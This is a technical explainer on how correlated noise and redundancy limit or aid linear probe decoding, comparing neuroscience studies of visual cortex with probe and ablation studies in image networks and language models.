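A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a layer's thousands of units. If each unit carried a weak signal and varied independently, the variation would average out, and a probe could read almost any concept nearly perfectly from a large enough layer. When units vary together, their shared variation may not average out. Whether this limits the probe's accuracy depends on how the shared variation lines up with the signal direction Δμ.

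### The saturation formula

Suppose a concept shifts each of N units by the same amount δ. Within a class, each unit has variance σ², and every pair of units has correlation ρ. No unit differs from any other, so the best probe weights them equally and its score is their sum. The concept shifts the sum by Nδ. The variance of the sum consists of N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ², which gives

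d′² = (Nδ)² / (Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²) = Nδ² / (σ²(1 + (N−1)ρ))

With ρ = 0, d′² grows in proportion to N. With any positive ρ, the numerator and denominator eventually grow at the same rate, and d′² levels off at

δ² / (σ²ρ)

If δ/σ = 0.5 and the variation is Gaussian, a single unit classifies 60% of inputs correctly. A hundred independent units have a d′² of 25 and an accuracy of about 99%. With a correlation of 0.1 between units, d′² falls to 25/10.9 = 2.3 and accuracy to about 78%. Adding more units barely helps, because d′² cannot exceed 2.5, the value for ten independent units.

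Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, make the same argument for neurons and place the turning point at about 1/ρ units. They describe 0.1 as a typical correlation in cortex and retina, so the effect should appear in populations of a few dozen neurons. In a population of 100, one more neuron adds less than 1% of what an independent neuron would add.

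### When the same correlation helps

Now let the concept raise half of the units by δ and lower the other half by δ, and leave the correlation at 0.1 for every pair. The best probe subtracts the second half from the first. Its signal is still Nδ, but the fluctuations that all units share now cancel, and

d′² = Nδ² / (σ²(1−ρ))

This grows without limit and is slightly larger than the value for independent units. At N = 100, the error rate is 0.42%, compared with 0.62% without correlations.

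Opposite signs are not necessary. If all the shifts have the same sign but differ in size, a probe can still exploit the differences. Let m be the average shift and v the variance of the shifts across units. Then

d′² = Nm² / (σ²(1 + (N−1)ρ)) + Nv / (σ²(1−ρ))

Only the left-hand term saturates. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear probe when the average size of the shift is 0.5σ. In the last column, half of the units shift by 0.4σ and half by 0.6σ.

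| Units | Independent | ρ = 0.1, equal shifts | ρ = 0.1, opposite signs | ρ = 0.1, uneven shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% | 71.7% | 79.8% | 72.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 77.6% | 99.6% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 78.4% | ~100% | 96.7% |

Neurons differ in their tuning, so the equal-shift case is a poor model of most populations. *The Sign Rule and Beyond* points out that the classical result, in which positive correlations stop information from growing in proportion to population size, does not generalise to neurons with varied tuning. Under its sign rule, a noise correlation between two neurons helps decoding when its sign is opposite to that of their signal correlation. The signal correlation is positive if the stimulus shifts both neurons' responses in the same direction.

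The benefit can be much larger than in the table. In *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014) modelled two pools of neurons, one preferring each of two stimuli, with stronger correlations across the pools than within them. When one pool fires more than usual, so does the other, and the difference between them stays almost constant. With 50 units in each pool, δ/σ = 0.5, and correlations of 0.01 within pools and 0.025 across them, the formula gives a d′² of 104. The probe would make about one error in six million, compared with one in 160 for independent units. They also found that correlations of 0.01 to 0.03 could cut errors by orders of magnitude in populations of fewer than a hundred neurons. This requires a particular pattern of correlations and a decoder that weights the pools correctly.

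### The general rule

Every covariance matrix has N perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the variation is uncorrelated. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th eigenvector and θᵢ the angle between that eigenvector and Δμ. In these coordinates, Σ⁻¹ divides each component by its variance, so

d′² = |Δμ|² (cos²θ₁/λ₁ + cos²θ₂/λ₂ + … + cos²θ_N/λ_N)

Each squared cosine is the share of the signal's squared length that lies along one eigenvector, so the squared cosines add up to 1. The formula divides each share by the variance along that eigenvector. Variation along an eigenvector perpendicular to the signal has a squared cosine of zero, so it does not limit decoding, however large it is.

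In the example with 100 units, the direction in which all units rise and fall together has a variance of 10.9σ², and every other direction has a variance of 0.9σ². The signal lies entirely in the noisy direction if the shifts are equal, and entirely in a quiet one if they have opposite signs. With shifts of 0.4σ and 0.6σ, only 4% of the signal lies in a quiet direction, but at 1,000 units this 4% accounts for 82% of d′².

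Noise along one direction can destroy only the part of the signal that lies along that direction. If that part is 30% of the signal's squared length, the other 70% remains readable even if the variance along the noisy direction is infinite. Correlations can cap d′² as a layer grows only if almost all of the signal lies in directions whose variance grows with the number of units. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, a study of how the hippocampus represents an animal's location, measures the squared cosines between the signal and the noise components because information saturates sooner when the largest components align more closely with the signal.

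The directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most informative. In mouse visual cortex, Kafashan and colleagues found that the few dimensions with most of the shared noise did not contain a comparably large share of the information. Researchers often reduce activations to their leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, before fitting a probe. This reduction can discard the low-variance directions that contribute most to d′².

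The same reasoning shows when a new unit is worth adding. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, derive the gain in information from adding one neuron to a population. For a concept probe, linear regression can predict the new unit's within-class fluctuations from those of the existing units. Applying the same regression to the existing units' shifts gives a predicted shift for the new unit. The unit adds information whenever its actual shift differs from this prediction, even if its actual shift is zero, and adds none if the two are equal.

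### Variation that no linear readout can remove

Suppose that part of the within-class variation is a random multiple of Δμ itself. Two inputs of the same class then differ in the same way as inputs of different classes do, only by a smaller amount. If the random multiple has variance ε and the remaining variation has covariance Σ₀, then

Σ = Σ₀ + εΔμΔμᵀ

Let I₀ = ΔμᵀΣ₀⁻¹Δμ, the value d′² would have without the extra variation. Multiplying all of a probe's weights by a constant does not affect how well it separates the classes, so assume that wᵀΔμ = 1. The variance of the score is then wᵀΣ₀w + ε, and the squared separation is 1 divided by this variance. A good choice of w can reduce wᵀΣ₀w to 1/I₀, but no choice changes ε. The best readout therefore has

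1/d′² = 1/I₀ + ε, or d′² = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

d′² stays below 1/ε no matter how fast I₀ grows with the number of units. Neuroscientists call this kind of variation information-limiting or differential correlations. The case of equal shifts is one example, with ε = ρσ²/δ².

A small ε is hard to detect from the correlations between pairs of units. If ε = 0.04, the shared variation has a standard deviation of one-fifth of the distance between the class means. For units with a δ/σ of 0.5 before this variation is included, it produces a correlation of only 0.01 between any two units. Yet the shared variation halves d′² at 100 units, from 25 to 12.5, and keeps d′ below 5 however many units are recorded. In a real recording, much larger but harmless correlations would usually hide such a small one.

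Noise in the input produces exactly this pattern of correlation. If noise in the eye makes a stimulus at angle θ look like one at θ + η, every neuron downstream responds as if the angle were θ + η. The population's response is f(θ + η) ≈ f(θ) + ηf′(θ), so the error moves it along the signal direction f′(θ) and adds Var(η)·f′f′ᵀ to the covariance. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, argue that cortex must contain such correlations because it inherits noise from the smaller population of neurons that supplies its input. Models in which information grows in proportion to the number of cortical neurons leave out this inherited noise. Yang and colleagues make the same point about nonlinear codes, arguing that the extra statistics available from a large population cannot contain more information than its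 input did.

Once a code has reached such a limit, further noise removes little of its information. *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* (2016) calculates how much information survives when a population passes its activity to a second noisy layer. If the first layer's information is close to 1/ε, the loss is small unless the second layer's variance exceeds the first's by a factor of roughly the number of neurons. The loss is small because the second layer can average out its own independent noise, and the limit was already present in the signal it received.

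The bound applies to d′² and linear Fisher information, but not to every measure of information. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) simulates two neurons with information-limiting correlations. Stronger correlations always reduced the Fisher information but increased the mutual information between the stimulus and the responses. Fisher information covers only small changes around one stimulus. The study attributes the difference to the curvature of the neurons' joint response over a wider range of stimuli.

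A single covariance matrix cannot show whether variation is information-limiting. For any finite set of units, subtracting εΔμΔμᵀ from Σ leaves a valid covariance matrix as long as ε is at most 1/d′², so the decomposition always exists. It is meaningful only as a claim that I₀ keeps growing as N increases while ε stays fixed. Moosavi and colleagues prove that if information rises towards a finite limit in ever larger subsets of a fixed population, the covariance can always be written in this form, with ε fixed at 1 divided by that limit. Their proof holds for any covariance matrix, whereas earlier proofs covered only special cases.

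### Does visual cortex reach a limit?

In most recordings, noise correlations reduce the information that a population encodes. The usual evidence comes from shuffling each neuron's responses separately across trials of the same stimulus. Each neuron keeps its average response and variance, but the neurons no longer fluctuate together. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022) reviews such experiments and reports that shuffling usually raises the measured information, by more in larger populations. Correlations can reduce information without imposing a ceiling on it, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the primary visual cortex (V1) has enough neurons to reach one.

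Kafashan and colleagues found that information about the direction of a moving pattern grew more and more slowly as they included more of the roughly 330 neurons in a recording. After shuffling, it grew in a straight line. They then assumed that the harmless part of the variation would allow information to grow in proportion to N, so that I₀ = cN and

1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

where I∞ is the limit for an infinite population. A plot of 1/I against 1/N should then be a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞. The points fitted a line almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.999, and the intercepts were above zero in every session. The saturating model also beat a model of unlimited linear growth in almost all comparisons, though only narrowly in the session reported in most detail. On shuffled data, the linear model won, so the method was not simply biased towards finding a limit.

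From these fits, Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of the area's hundreds of thousands of neurons would encode 95% of the available information. When they raised the contrast of the pattern from 10% to 25%, the recorded information increased for most pairs of directions in four sessions, and the estimated limit increased in three of the four. These increases would be expected if the limit comes from the information that the eye provides.

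Moosavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from much larger recordings that Stringer and colleagues had published. These cover 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, which saw stationary stripes at angles between 43° and 47°. Moosavi and colleagues split the trials at 45° and studied how well the neurons distinguished the two groups. They measured how each term in the eigenvector formula changed with the number of neurons in a random subset, rather than fitting a curve to the information directly.

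Two regularities emerged. The eigenvalues kept the same overall shape at every subset size, apart from a rescaling with an exponent α. The squared cosines were proportional to λ^γ, so the signal lay disproportionately in the noisier directions. If γ is 1, the extra signal in the noisy directions exactly offsets their greater variance, and information grows in proportion to N. If γ is 2, the signal lies so heavily in the noisiest directions that information saturates. The boundary between unlimited growth and saturation is

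γ_c = (2 + α) / (1 + α)

In one mouse, α was 0.164, which puts the boundary at 1.86, and γ was 1.42. Information should then grow roughly as N^0.52, so doubling the number of neurons would increase it by about 43%. The other four mice gave similar results. Correcting for the limited number of trials changed the averages to 0.10 for α and 1.26 for γ, and γ stayed below the boundary in every animal.

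A third analysis, *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes* (Le and Wei, 2026), uses some of the same data. It divides the recorded neurons into two halves and decodes the stimulus from each half separately. Noise private to one half affects only that half's estimate, while an error inherited from the input affects both estimates in the same way. The covariance of the two errors therefore estimates the variance of the information-limiting noise. In simulations, this covariance stayed near zero when all neurons became more or less responsive together, a change that correlates their activity without limiting information.

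Le and Wei estimated that the limiting noise had a standard deviation of 0.26° for the recordings between 43° and 47°, and 0.82° for those with stripes at all angles. A limit of 0.26° would still allow a d′ of about 3.8 for two orientations 1° apart. The method gave a much larger estimate, about 8°, for neurons that track the direction of a mouse's head. Models of that system predict such noise because its activity forms a bump on a ring, and any drift of the bump looks exactly like a turn of the head.

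| | Neurons per recording | Quantity extrapolated or estimated | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafashan and colleagues | 273–386 | Information, assuming I₀ = cN | Limit, 95% reached with tens of thousands of neurons |
| Moosavi and colleagues | 17,631–21,469 | Eigenvalues and their alignment with the signal | Growth without limit, roughly as N^0.5 |
| Le and Wei | Typically more than 10,000 | Errors shared by two halves of the population | Small limiting noise, 0.26° to 0.82° |

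The conclusions differ mainly because each method makes a different assumption about unrecorded neurons. Moosavi and colleagues object that a good fit to the saturating formula cannot prove that a limit exists, since I₀ could be any growing function and ε is unknown. For example, if half of the units shift by 0.49σ and half by 0.51σ, with a correlation of 0.1, the formula for uneven shifts gives a d′² of 2.46 at 300 units, which seems to be approaching 2.5. But d′² reaches 4.7 at 20,000 units and 114 at a million. A recording of 300 neurons would not be enough to distinguish this population from one with a real limit. Kafashan and colleagues compared saturation with linear growth, but slow growth without a limit looks more like saturation than like a straight line.

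Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate, because they assume that their power laws hold in larger populations. Their result depends on directions with very little variance, which are hard to measure with about 1,900 to 2,700 trials per group. However, ignoring these directions can create a false limit. When Moosavi and colleagues simulated a population with no limit on information and applied an earlier method that keeps only a few dimensions, the estimated information saturated.

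Le and Wei's positive estimate is also inconclusive. Their derivation assumes that the errors of the two halves are independent apart from the limiting noise. If noise spreads across the whole population in many directions, as Moosavi and colleagues found, two halves of a finite population can share errors that would shrink as the population grew. The decoder also treated neurons as independent, so both halves may have contained shared noise that a better decoder would have cancelled. For the recordings between 43° and 47°, the estimate was still falling slightly beyond 5,000 neurons. The journal's editors called the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete and asked for further tests of bias.

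Le and Wei's results explain part of the disagreement with smaller recordings. When they reduced the data to about the number of neurons in earlier studies and used ordinary decoding, the apparent limiting noise rose to about 4°, close to the values above 5° that those studies reported. The stimuli also differed. Kafashan and colleagues used faint moving patterns and compared directions 45° apart, while the larger recordings tested much smaller differences in orientation.

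All sides can accept that information must eventually stop growing, since V1 cannot contain more information about a stimulus than the eye sends it. Moosavi and colleagues leave this constraint out of their theory. The dispute is over whether noise correlations nearly stop this growth within V1's several hundred thousand neurons. The recordings of 20,000 neurons make an early limit unlikely but don't rule out a later one.

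### Variation along a concept's direction in a network

A researcher can calculate d′ for a whole network layer without extrapolating, but the theory still helps explain why a probe on thousands of units may stop at 85% accuracy. Either some within-class variation must lie along the concept's signal direction, or the directions with little within-class variation must contain too little of the signal. Variation along the signal direction has at least three plausible sources.

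Ambiguous inputs are one source of this variation. A review such as "Well, that was certainly a film" may be favourable or not, and a network that represents its best guess will put it somewhere between the two class means. Inputs of the same class then spread along Δμ according to how clearly they indicate the class. This is the closest counterpart of noise inherited from the eye. If the text does not determine the answer, no decoder of any token or layer can remove the resulting errors. Le and Wei found something similar over time in monkey prefrontal cortex, where 40 milliseconds of activity from a large population gave an estimated limit almost as high as 300 milliseconds did. The limiting noise persisted, so a longer recording did not average it out. A network may also be uncertain about a fact that an informed reader would know, which would spread true statements along a truth direction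 in the same way.

Graded concepts produce the same variation even when there is no uncertainty. Favourable reviews range from mild approval to delight, and if the label records only "favourable", that difference counts as noise. Suppose that activations encode favourability on a scale from −1 to 1, that all values are equally common, and that the label is positive whenever the value is above zero. The class means are then −0.5 and 0.5, and the variance within each class is 1/12. So ε is 1/12, and d′ cannot exceed 3.5, which would correspond to 96% accuracy if the variation were Gaussian. But a threshold at zero classifies every input correctly once other variation has averaged out, so the limit on d′ does not limit accuracy here. A researcher can detect this case by replacing the labels with ratings and checking whether the probe's score rises with the ratings within each class.

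The third source is a concept that often occurs with the one being decoded. Suppose concepts A and B each move the activation by 1, and B is present in 70% of inputs with A and 30% of inputs without it. Suppose also that all other variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. If B's direction is perpendicular to A's, a probe for A has a d′² of 25.6, slightly more than the 25 it would have without B, because B's presence is evidence of A. If the directions are 45° apart, d′² falls to 17.4, and if they coincide, it falls to 7.8. At 45°, the probe can still use the part of A's direction that B does not affect. All of B's variation becomes information-limiting only when the directions coincide. The number of concepts that share a layer determines how often such overlaps occur.

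Some related concepts do overlap in language models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) fitted probes for many quantities involved in arithmetic, such as individual digits of the answer. Of 1,620 candidate cases, 89% were decodable. On average, the probe subspaces of 80% of concept pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication aligned more closely than chance. This is partly because related quantities depend on the same digits, so according to the study, probe accuracy alone is not evidence of a structure specific to one concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises a similar concern about grammar, that a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activations identify the word, which usually determines the category.

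For graded and co-occurring concepts, the 1/ε limit applies to linear readouts but not necessarily to other decoders. The limit also depends on the dataset. If B is present in every input or in none, its variation disappears from Σ, even though the network and the direction for A are unchanged.

### Many classes at once

The correlations considered so far are between units, within one class. Two studies examine how correlations between classes affect a vision network's ability to separate hundreds of them. In *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022) study similarities between the activation patterns of different classes.

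All activations for a class, such as those produced by pictures of birds, can be modelled as a cloud with a centre and several axes along which it spreads. Each of P clouds in a layer of N units is randomly labelled positive or negative. The capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which one linear boundary can almost always separate all the positive clouds from all the negative ones without error. It is 2 for single points in random positions and lower for clouds that take up space.

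For spherical clouds, Wakhloo and colleagues found that capacity depends on correlations only through a rescaling of the clouds. Let r₀ be the distance of the centres from the origin and r the radius of the clouds. If the centres have correlation ψ with each other and the axes have correlation λ, the capacity at zero margin depends on

r√(1−λ) / (r₀√(1−ψ))

and on the number of axes. A smaller ratio means a higher capacity. Correlated centres act like centres nearer the origin, and if they become identical, the capacity falls to zero. Correlated axes act like a smaller radius. A correlation of 0.75 between the axes, for example, has the same effect as halving the radius, because √0.25 = 0.5. If all classes spread along the same axes, a single boundary can run parallel to those axes and avoid the variation of every class at once. This matches the rule for d′², since variation does no harm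 when the readout can be perpendicular to it without losing the signal.

Wakhloo and colleagues then tested a more general formula on ResNet50, an image network, trained without labels using SimCLR. Their formula estimated the measured capacity accurately, while an earlier approximation, which removed only the main correlations between centres, was much too high in later layers. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) extends the theory to quantities such as an object's size or position. The readout must now predict the right value to within a fixed tolerance, and correlations again act by rescaling the clouds. In recordings from macaques, capacity for size and position was higher in visual area V4 than in the raw pixels, and higher still in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing.

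A layer with low capacity can still have a high d′ for a particular concept. Capacity is defined over random groupings of classes and allows no errors, so a few extreme inputs can reduce it, whereas d′ is defined for one chosen concept and depends on averages. For example, a layer could have a low capacity for object classes and still allow nearly perfect decoding of whether a picture shows an animal.

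### A test for language models

No published study appears to have measured how correlations between a language model's units affect d′ as the number of units grows. The closest is *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*, which applied the shuffle test to the outputs of a model of the retina. Shuffled outputs were easier to discriminate at every population size, and the most informative direction was close to the noisiest one.

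The same test would be simple to run on a language model. A researcher would record one layer's activations for a labelled dataset, draw random subsets of units of increasing size, and calculate d′² for each. The calculation must use separate data for fitting and testing, or correct for bias, because d′² looks too high when there are few examples per unit. The researcher would then shuffle each unit's values among inputs with the same label and repeat the calculation. With enough data, the shuffled value is simply

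d′²(shuffled) = δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + … + δ_N²/σ_N²

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, and the concept shifts each by a tenth of its standard deviation. A probe on one unit would be right 52% of the time, while a probe on the whole layer, shuffled to remove correlations, would have a d′² of 41 and be right 99.9% of the time. If the best linear probe on the real activations reached only 85%, its d′² would be about 4.3, so correlated variation would have removed roughly 90% of d′². If the curve for the real activations flattened well before 4,096 units, most of the readable signal would be available in a fraction of the layer. If that curve ran above the shuffled one, the correlations would be making the concept easier to decode.

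Le and Wei's method could then help identify the variation responsible. The researcher would fit one probe to each half of the units and look for inputs that both probes place unusually high or low for their class. If those inputs were vague, the likely source would be ambiguity. If they were unusually strong or weak examples, that would suggest a graded concept, and if they shared a topic, that would suggest a second concept. Repeating the test on a dataset without the vague inputs, or with the topic balanced across classes, would show how much of the gap each source explains.

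The size of the gap depends on the coordinates. Rotating the activations does not change the real d′², but it changes each unit's variance and therefore the shuffled value. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of Σ, the activations are already uncorrelated, so shuffling has no effect. Individual neurons are a natural choice of coordinates in a brain. In a transformer, individual units are a more natural choice inside a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately than in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Repeating the comparison in randomly rotated coordinates would show how much the result depends on this choice.

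## Redundancy across neurons

When units vary together, thousands of them may contain little more information about a concept than a few hundred do. Redundancy is the amount by which the information in a group of units falls short of the sum of what each unit contains alone. In terms of d′², it is

redundancy = d′²(shuffled) − d′²

The shuffled value is the sum of the single-unit values, so the shuffle test measures redundancy directly.

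Suppose a concept shifts each of two units by one standard deviation. Each unit alone has a d′² of 1, so the sum is 2. If the units have a within-class correlation of 0.5, the pair has a d′² of 2/1.5 = 1.33, and the redundancy is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67. If the correlation is 1, the second unit is a copy of the first and adds nothing. If it is −0.5, the pair has a d′² of 4, and the redundancy is −2. Negative redundancy is called synergy.

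Suppose two units each match a yes-or-no concept 90% of the time, with independent errors. They have no redundancy when measured by d′², but they do when measured by mutual information. Each contains 0.53 bits about the concept, but together they contain only 0.74 bits, because the concept contains only one bit of information.

Redundancy alone does not impose a hard limit, because a redundant code can still gain from every added unit. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1 and shifts of 0.4σ and 0.6σ, the single-unit d′² values of 1,000 units add up to 260, but their joint d′² is 13.6, so about 95% of the information is redundant. Doubling the layer to 2,000 units still raises the joint d′² to 24.7.

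### Random subsets of a layer

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes experiments from 2020 which found that 85% of the neurons in pretrained language models were redundant, and that a model adapted to one task could do without at least 92%. Those experiments selected which neurons to keep. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) instead kept a random subset of units in the second-to-last layer of image networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a new linear probe on that subset for a different classification task. With 20% of the layer's 2,048 units in ResNet50, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR10, a ten-class task, was within 5% of the full layer's. Results varied little between random subsets, so the useful information was not concentrated in a few units.

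Nanda and colleagues also estimated the smallest share of units that keeps 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

| Network (units in layer) | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (384) | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 (512) | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| VGG16 (4,096) | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

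For CIFAR10, these shares all amount to about 100 to 205 units, even though the widest layer has more than ten times as many units as the narrowest. Wide layers therefore look more redundant largely because the number of units a task needs grows much more slowly than the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with only eight units in this layer, probes needed over 90% of them.

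Networks trained on images altered to mislead them (adversarial training) were much more redundant than those trained with the standard loss. A larger training dataset also increased redundancy. As the number of units fell, accuracy dropped mostly in a few classes, so a probe with good average accuracy can still fail on particular concepts.

Some of this apparent redundancy may come from the ceiling on accuracy. If a layer's units were independent and had a total d′² of 60, a random fifth of them would still classify 96% of inputs correctly, compared with nearly 100% for the whole layer.

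A replication in language models is less open to this objection because its scores are further from the ceiling. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked each of four models about 21,000 medical questions and trained linear probes to predict which answers would be wrong. The probes read neurons in one of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. These blocks have 11,008 or 14,336 neurons.

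| Model | AUROC, all neurons | AUROC, 500 random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.807 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.782 | 0.789 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.739 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.815 | 0.859 |

In the Llama model, 500 random neurons scored higher than the full layer. If the neurons were independent and the full-layer score were accurate, these 500 would have reached an AUROC of only about 0.57. A subset cannot contain more information than the whole layer, so the full-layer probe, which had to fit 14,336 weights to about 17,000 training answers, probably overfit. Neurons chosen for their individual scores did better than random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and the advantage had disappeared by about 300.

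However, part of this redundant signal may reflect which dataset a question came from rather than whether the model made an error. The four datasets had very different error rates, ranging from 5% to 61% for BioMistral, so a probe could score well by recognising the dataset. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested probes within a single set of exam questions, the AUROC was only 0.59 or 0.60 for PMC-LLaMA but stayed at 0.79 or 0.86 for Llama.

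*NeuroActiSep* (2026) similarly compares selected neurons with 250 random sets of neurons at each set size from 4 to 256. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and set size. On another dataset, they never beat it for Qwen, and for two other models they lost their advantage in larger sets.

Redundancy also appears in embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare texts. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six text encoders on 26 tasks. Removing a random half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%. Correlation between dimensions did not seem to be the cause, because training that reduced the correlations did not change how much performance fell when the embedding was halved. They suggest that many dimensions make performance worse, so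 a random cut removes harmful dimensions along with useful ones. In the encoder E5-large, removing any one of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions slightly improved the average classification score. But each removal changed the score by less than 0.001, so some of these dimensions may not be harmful in general. When language models had to generate text from shortened embeddings, performance on some tasks fell severely.

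The number of dimensions a task needs also depends on the encoder. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two encoders classified texts almost as well with eight dimensions, 0.2% of the original number, as with all of them. E5-large lost about 13 points when its embeddings were cut to an eighth of their size. Performance fell more on retrieval and similarity judgements than on classification, presumably because they depend on finer distinctions between texts.

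### Different weights, equal scores

If two units are exact copies, a probe scores the same whether it puts all its weight on one or divides it between them. The same is nearly true of near-copies. Suppose a concept shifts two units by one standard deviation each, and their correlation is 0.95. With Gaussian variation, the best probe weights them equally and is right 69.4% of the time, while a probe that ignores one of them is right 69.1% of the time. Telling the two probes apart would take tens of thousands of test inputs. Σ⁻¹Δμ is still the only exactly optimal direction, but a researcher with a finite dataset cannot distinguish it from many others. A large weight therefore does not show that a concept is located in that unit, nor does a weight of zero show that the unit lacks information about it.

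*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) demonstrates this with probes that identify the language of a text. After directions that distinguish languages were removed, newly trained probes still reached at least 99.7% accuracy in every test. The removed directions were sufficient to identify the language but not necessary.

The neurons that best predict a concept can also change from token to token. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by how well each predicted wrong answers at different token positions. On average, the top 50 at two positions had no more than about three neurons in common. Yet the top 500 at each position arranged the same inputs very similarly, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similar information was available at both positions, but a list of the best neurons at one would have been of little use at the other.

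### How sparse probes choose neurons

Researchers often try to locate a concept by training a sparse probe, which gives most units a weight of zero. The usual method is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. If two units are copies, a weight of 1 on either adds the same penalty as a weight of 0.5 on each, so chance variation in the training sample determines which unit the probe keeps. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights instead. Splitting a weight of 1 into two halves lowers this penalty from 1 to 0.5, so training spreads the weight across similar units.

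In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier claim that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons predict its hallucinations, or false answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from Gemma 3 4B, kept the questions on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong, and trained an L1 probe on 348,160 neurons to tell the two groups apart. The probe selected nine neurons for TriviaQA and eight for biomedical questions, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.97. On a third dataset, it selected four neurons and had an AUROC of only 0.63.

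The choice of neurons was much less reliable than the detection. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues checked correlated above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selected set. When they ranked neurons with an L2 penalty instead, at most a quarter of the original selection remained at the top. Refitting the L1 probe on resampled training data produced sets with an average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. For sets of equal size, this means about 60% to 80% of the neurons were the same.

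This is far more agreement than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. The selections for TriviaQA and the biomedical questions also shared four neurons. So the probe's choice was partly arbitrary within groups of correlated neurons, but not across the whole network.

### Removing the most selective units

Redundancy may also explain why a network can lose its most selective units and still work. With equal shifts of 0.5σ and a correlation of 0.1, removing 10 of 100 units lowers d′² only from 2.29 to 2.27. In *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), Hayne and colleagues ablated (switched off) groups of units in four image networks. Removing highly selective units sometimes reduced performance, but only slightly. The units that probes identified as important overlapped only weakly with those whose removal did harm. Combining a unit's selectivity with its average activity predicted the damage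 better.

The role of average activity suggests that redundancy is only part of the explanation. A selective unit can be so weakly active that it has little effect on later layers. Redundant information also does not guarantee robust behaviour. A new probe can learn to use the surviving units, but the network's later layers have fixed weights. If those layers use only one of two copies of the information, removing that copy will disrupt the output even though the other remains.

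The same caution applies to the "hallucination neurons". Switching off the nine selected for TriviaQA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may be unrelated to which neurons were selected.

### What redundancy buys

A code that stores each piece of information in one place loses it when that place fails. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, apply this idea to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Their example of damage is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off a fraction D of the units in each layer. If a layer can transmit an amount of information C, a code without redundancy retains roughly

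C(1 − D)^N

after N such layers, because each layer loses a further share. A code with enough redundancy to repair the damage at every layer retains roughly C(1 − D). With 20% dropout and ten layers, this is 80% of C instead of 11%. Polysemantic neurons make such repair possible by spreading each concept over many units while letting each unit serve many concepts.

Marshall and Kirchner measure redundancy by how quickly the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix decline. In a redundant code, a few directions contain most of the variance, so the decline is steep. Networks trained with more dropout generally had steeper declines, as the theory predicts. But Nanda and colleagues, using different networks and a different measure, found that dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference to how well random subsets of units performed. They suspect that any sufficiently wide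 layer becomes redundant, whether or not its training rewards robustness.

Redundancy also helps a reader that has access to only a few units. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) recorded from visual area V4 while two monkeys learned to distinguish orientations in noisy images. Each monkey learned two tasks over several weeks. Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training, but by the end about half of the information in the average neuron was redundant.

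Redundancy increased during learning, contrary to a common view that the brain improves its code by removing redundancy. Information rose in individual neurons in all four learning periods and in the recorded population as a whole in three, so the increase in redundancy did not come from a loss of information there. Redundancy did not rise consistently when the monkeys viewed the images passively, which suggests that the increase depended on signals sent back from other brain areas during the task rather than on permanent rewiring.

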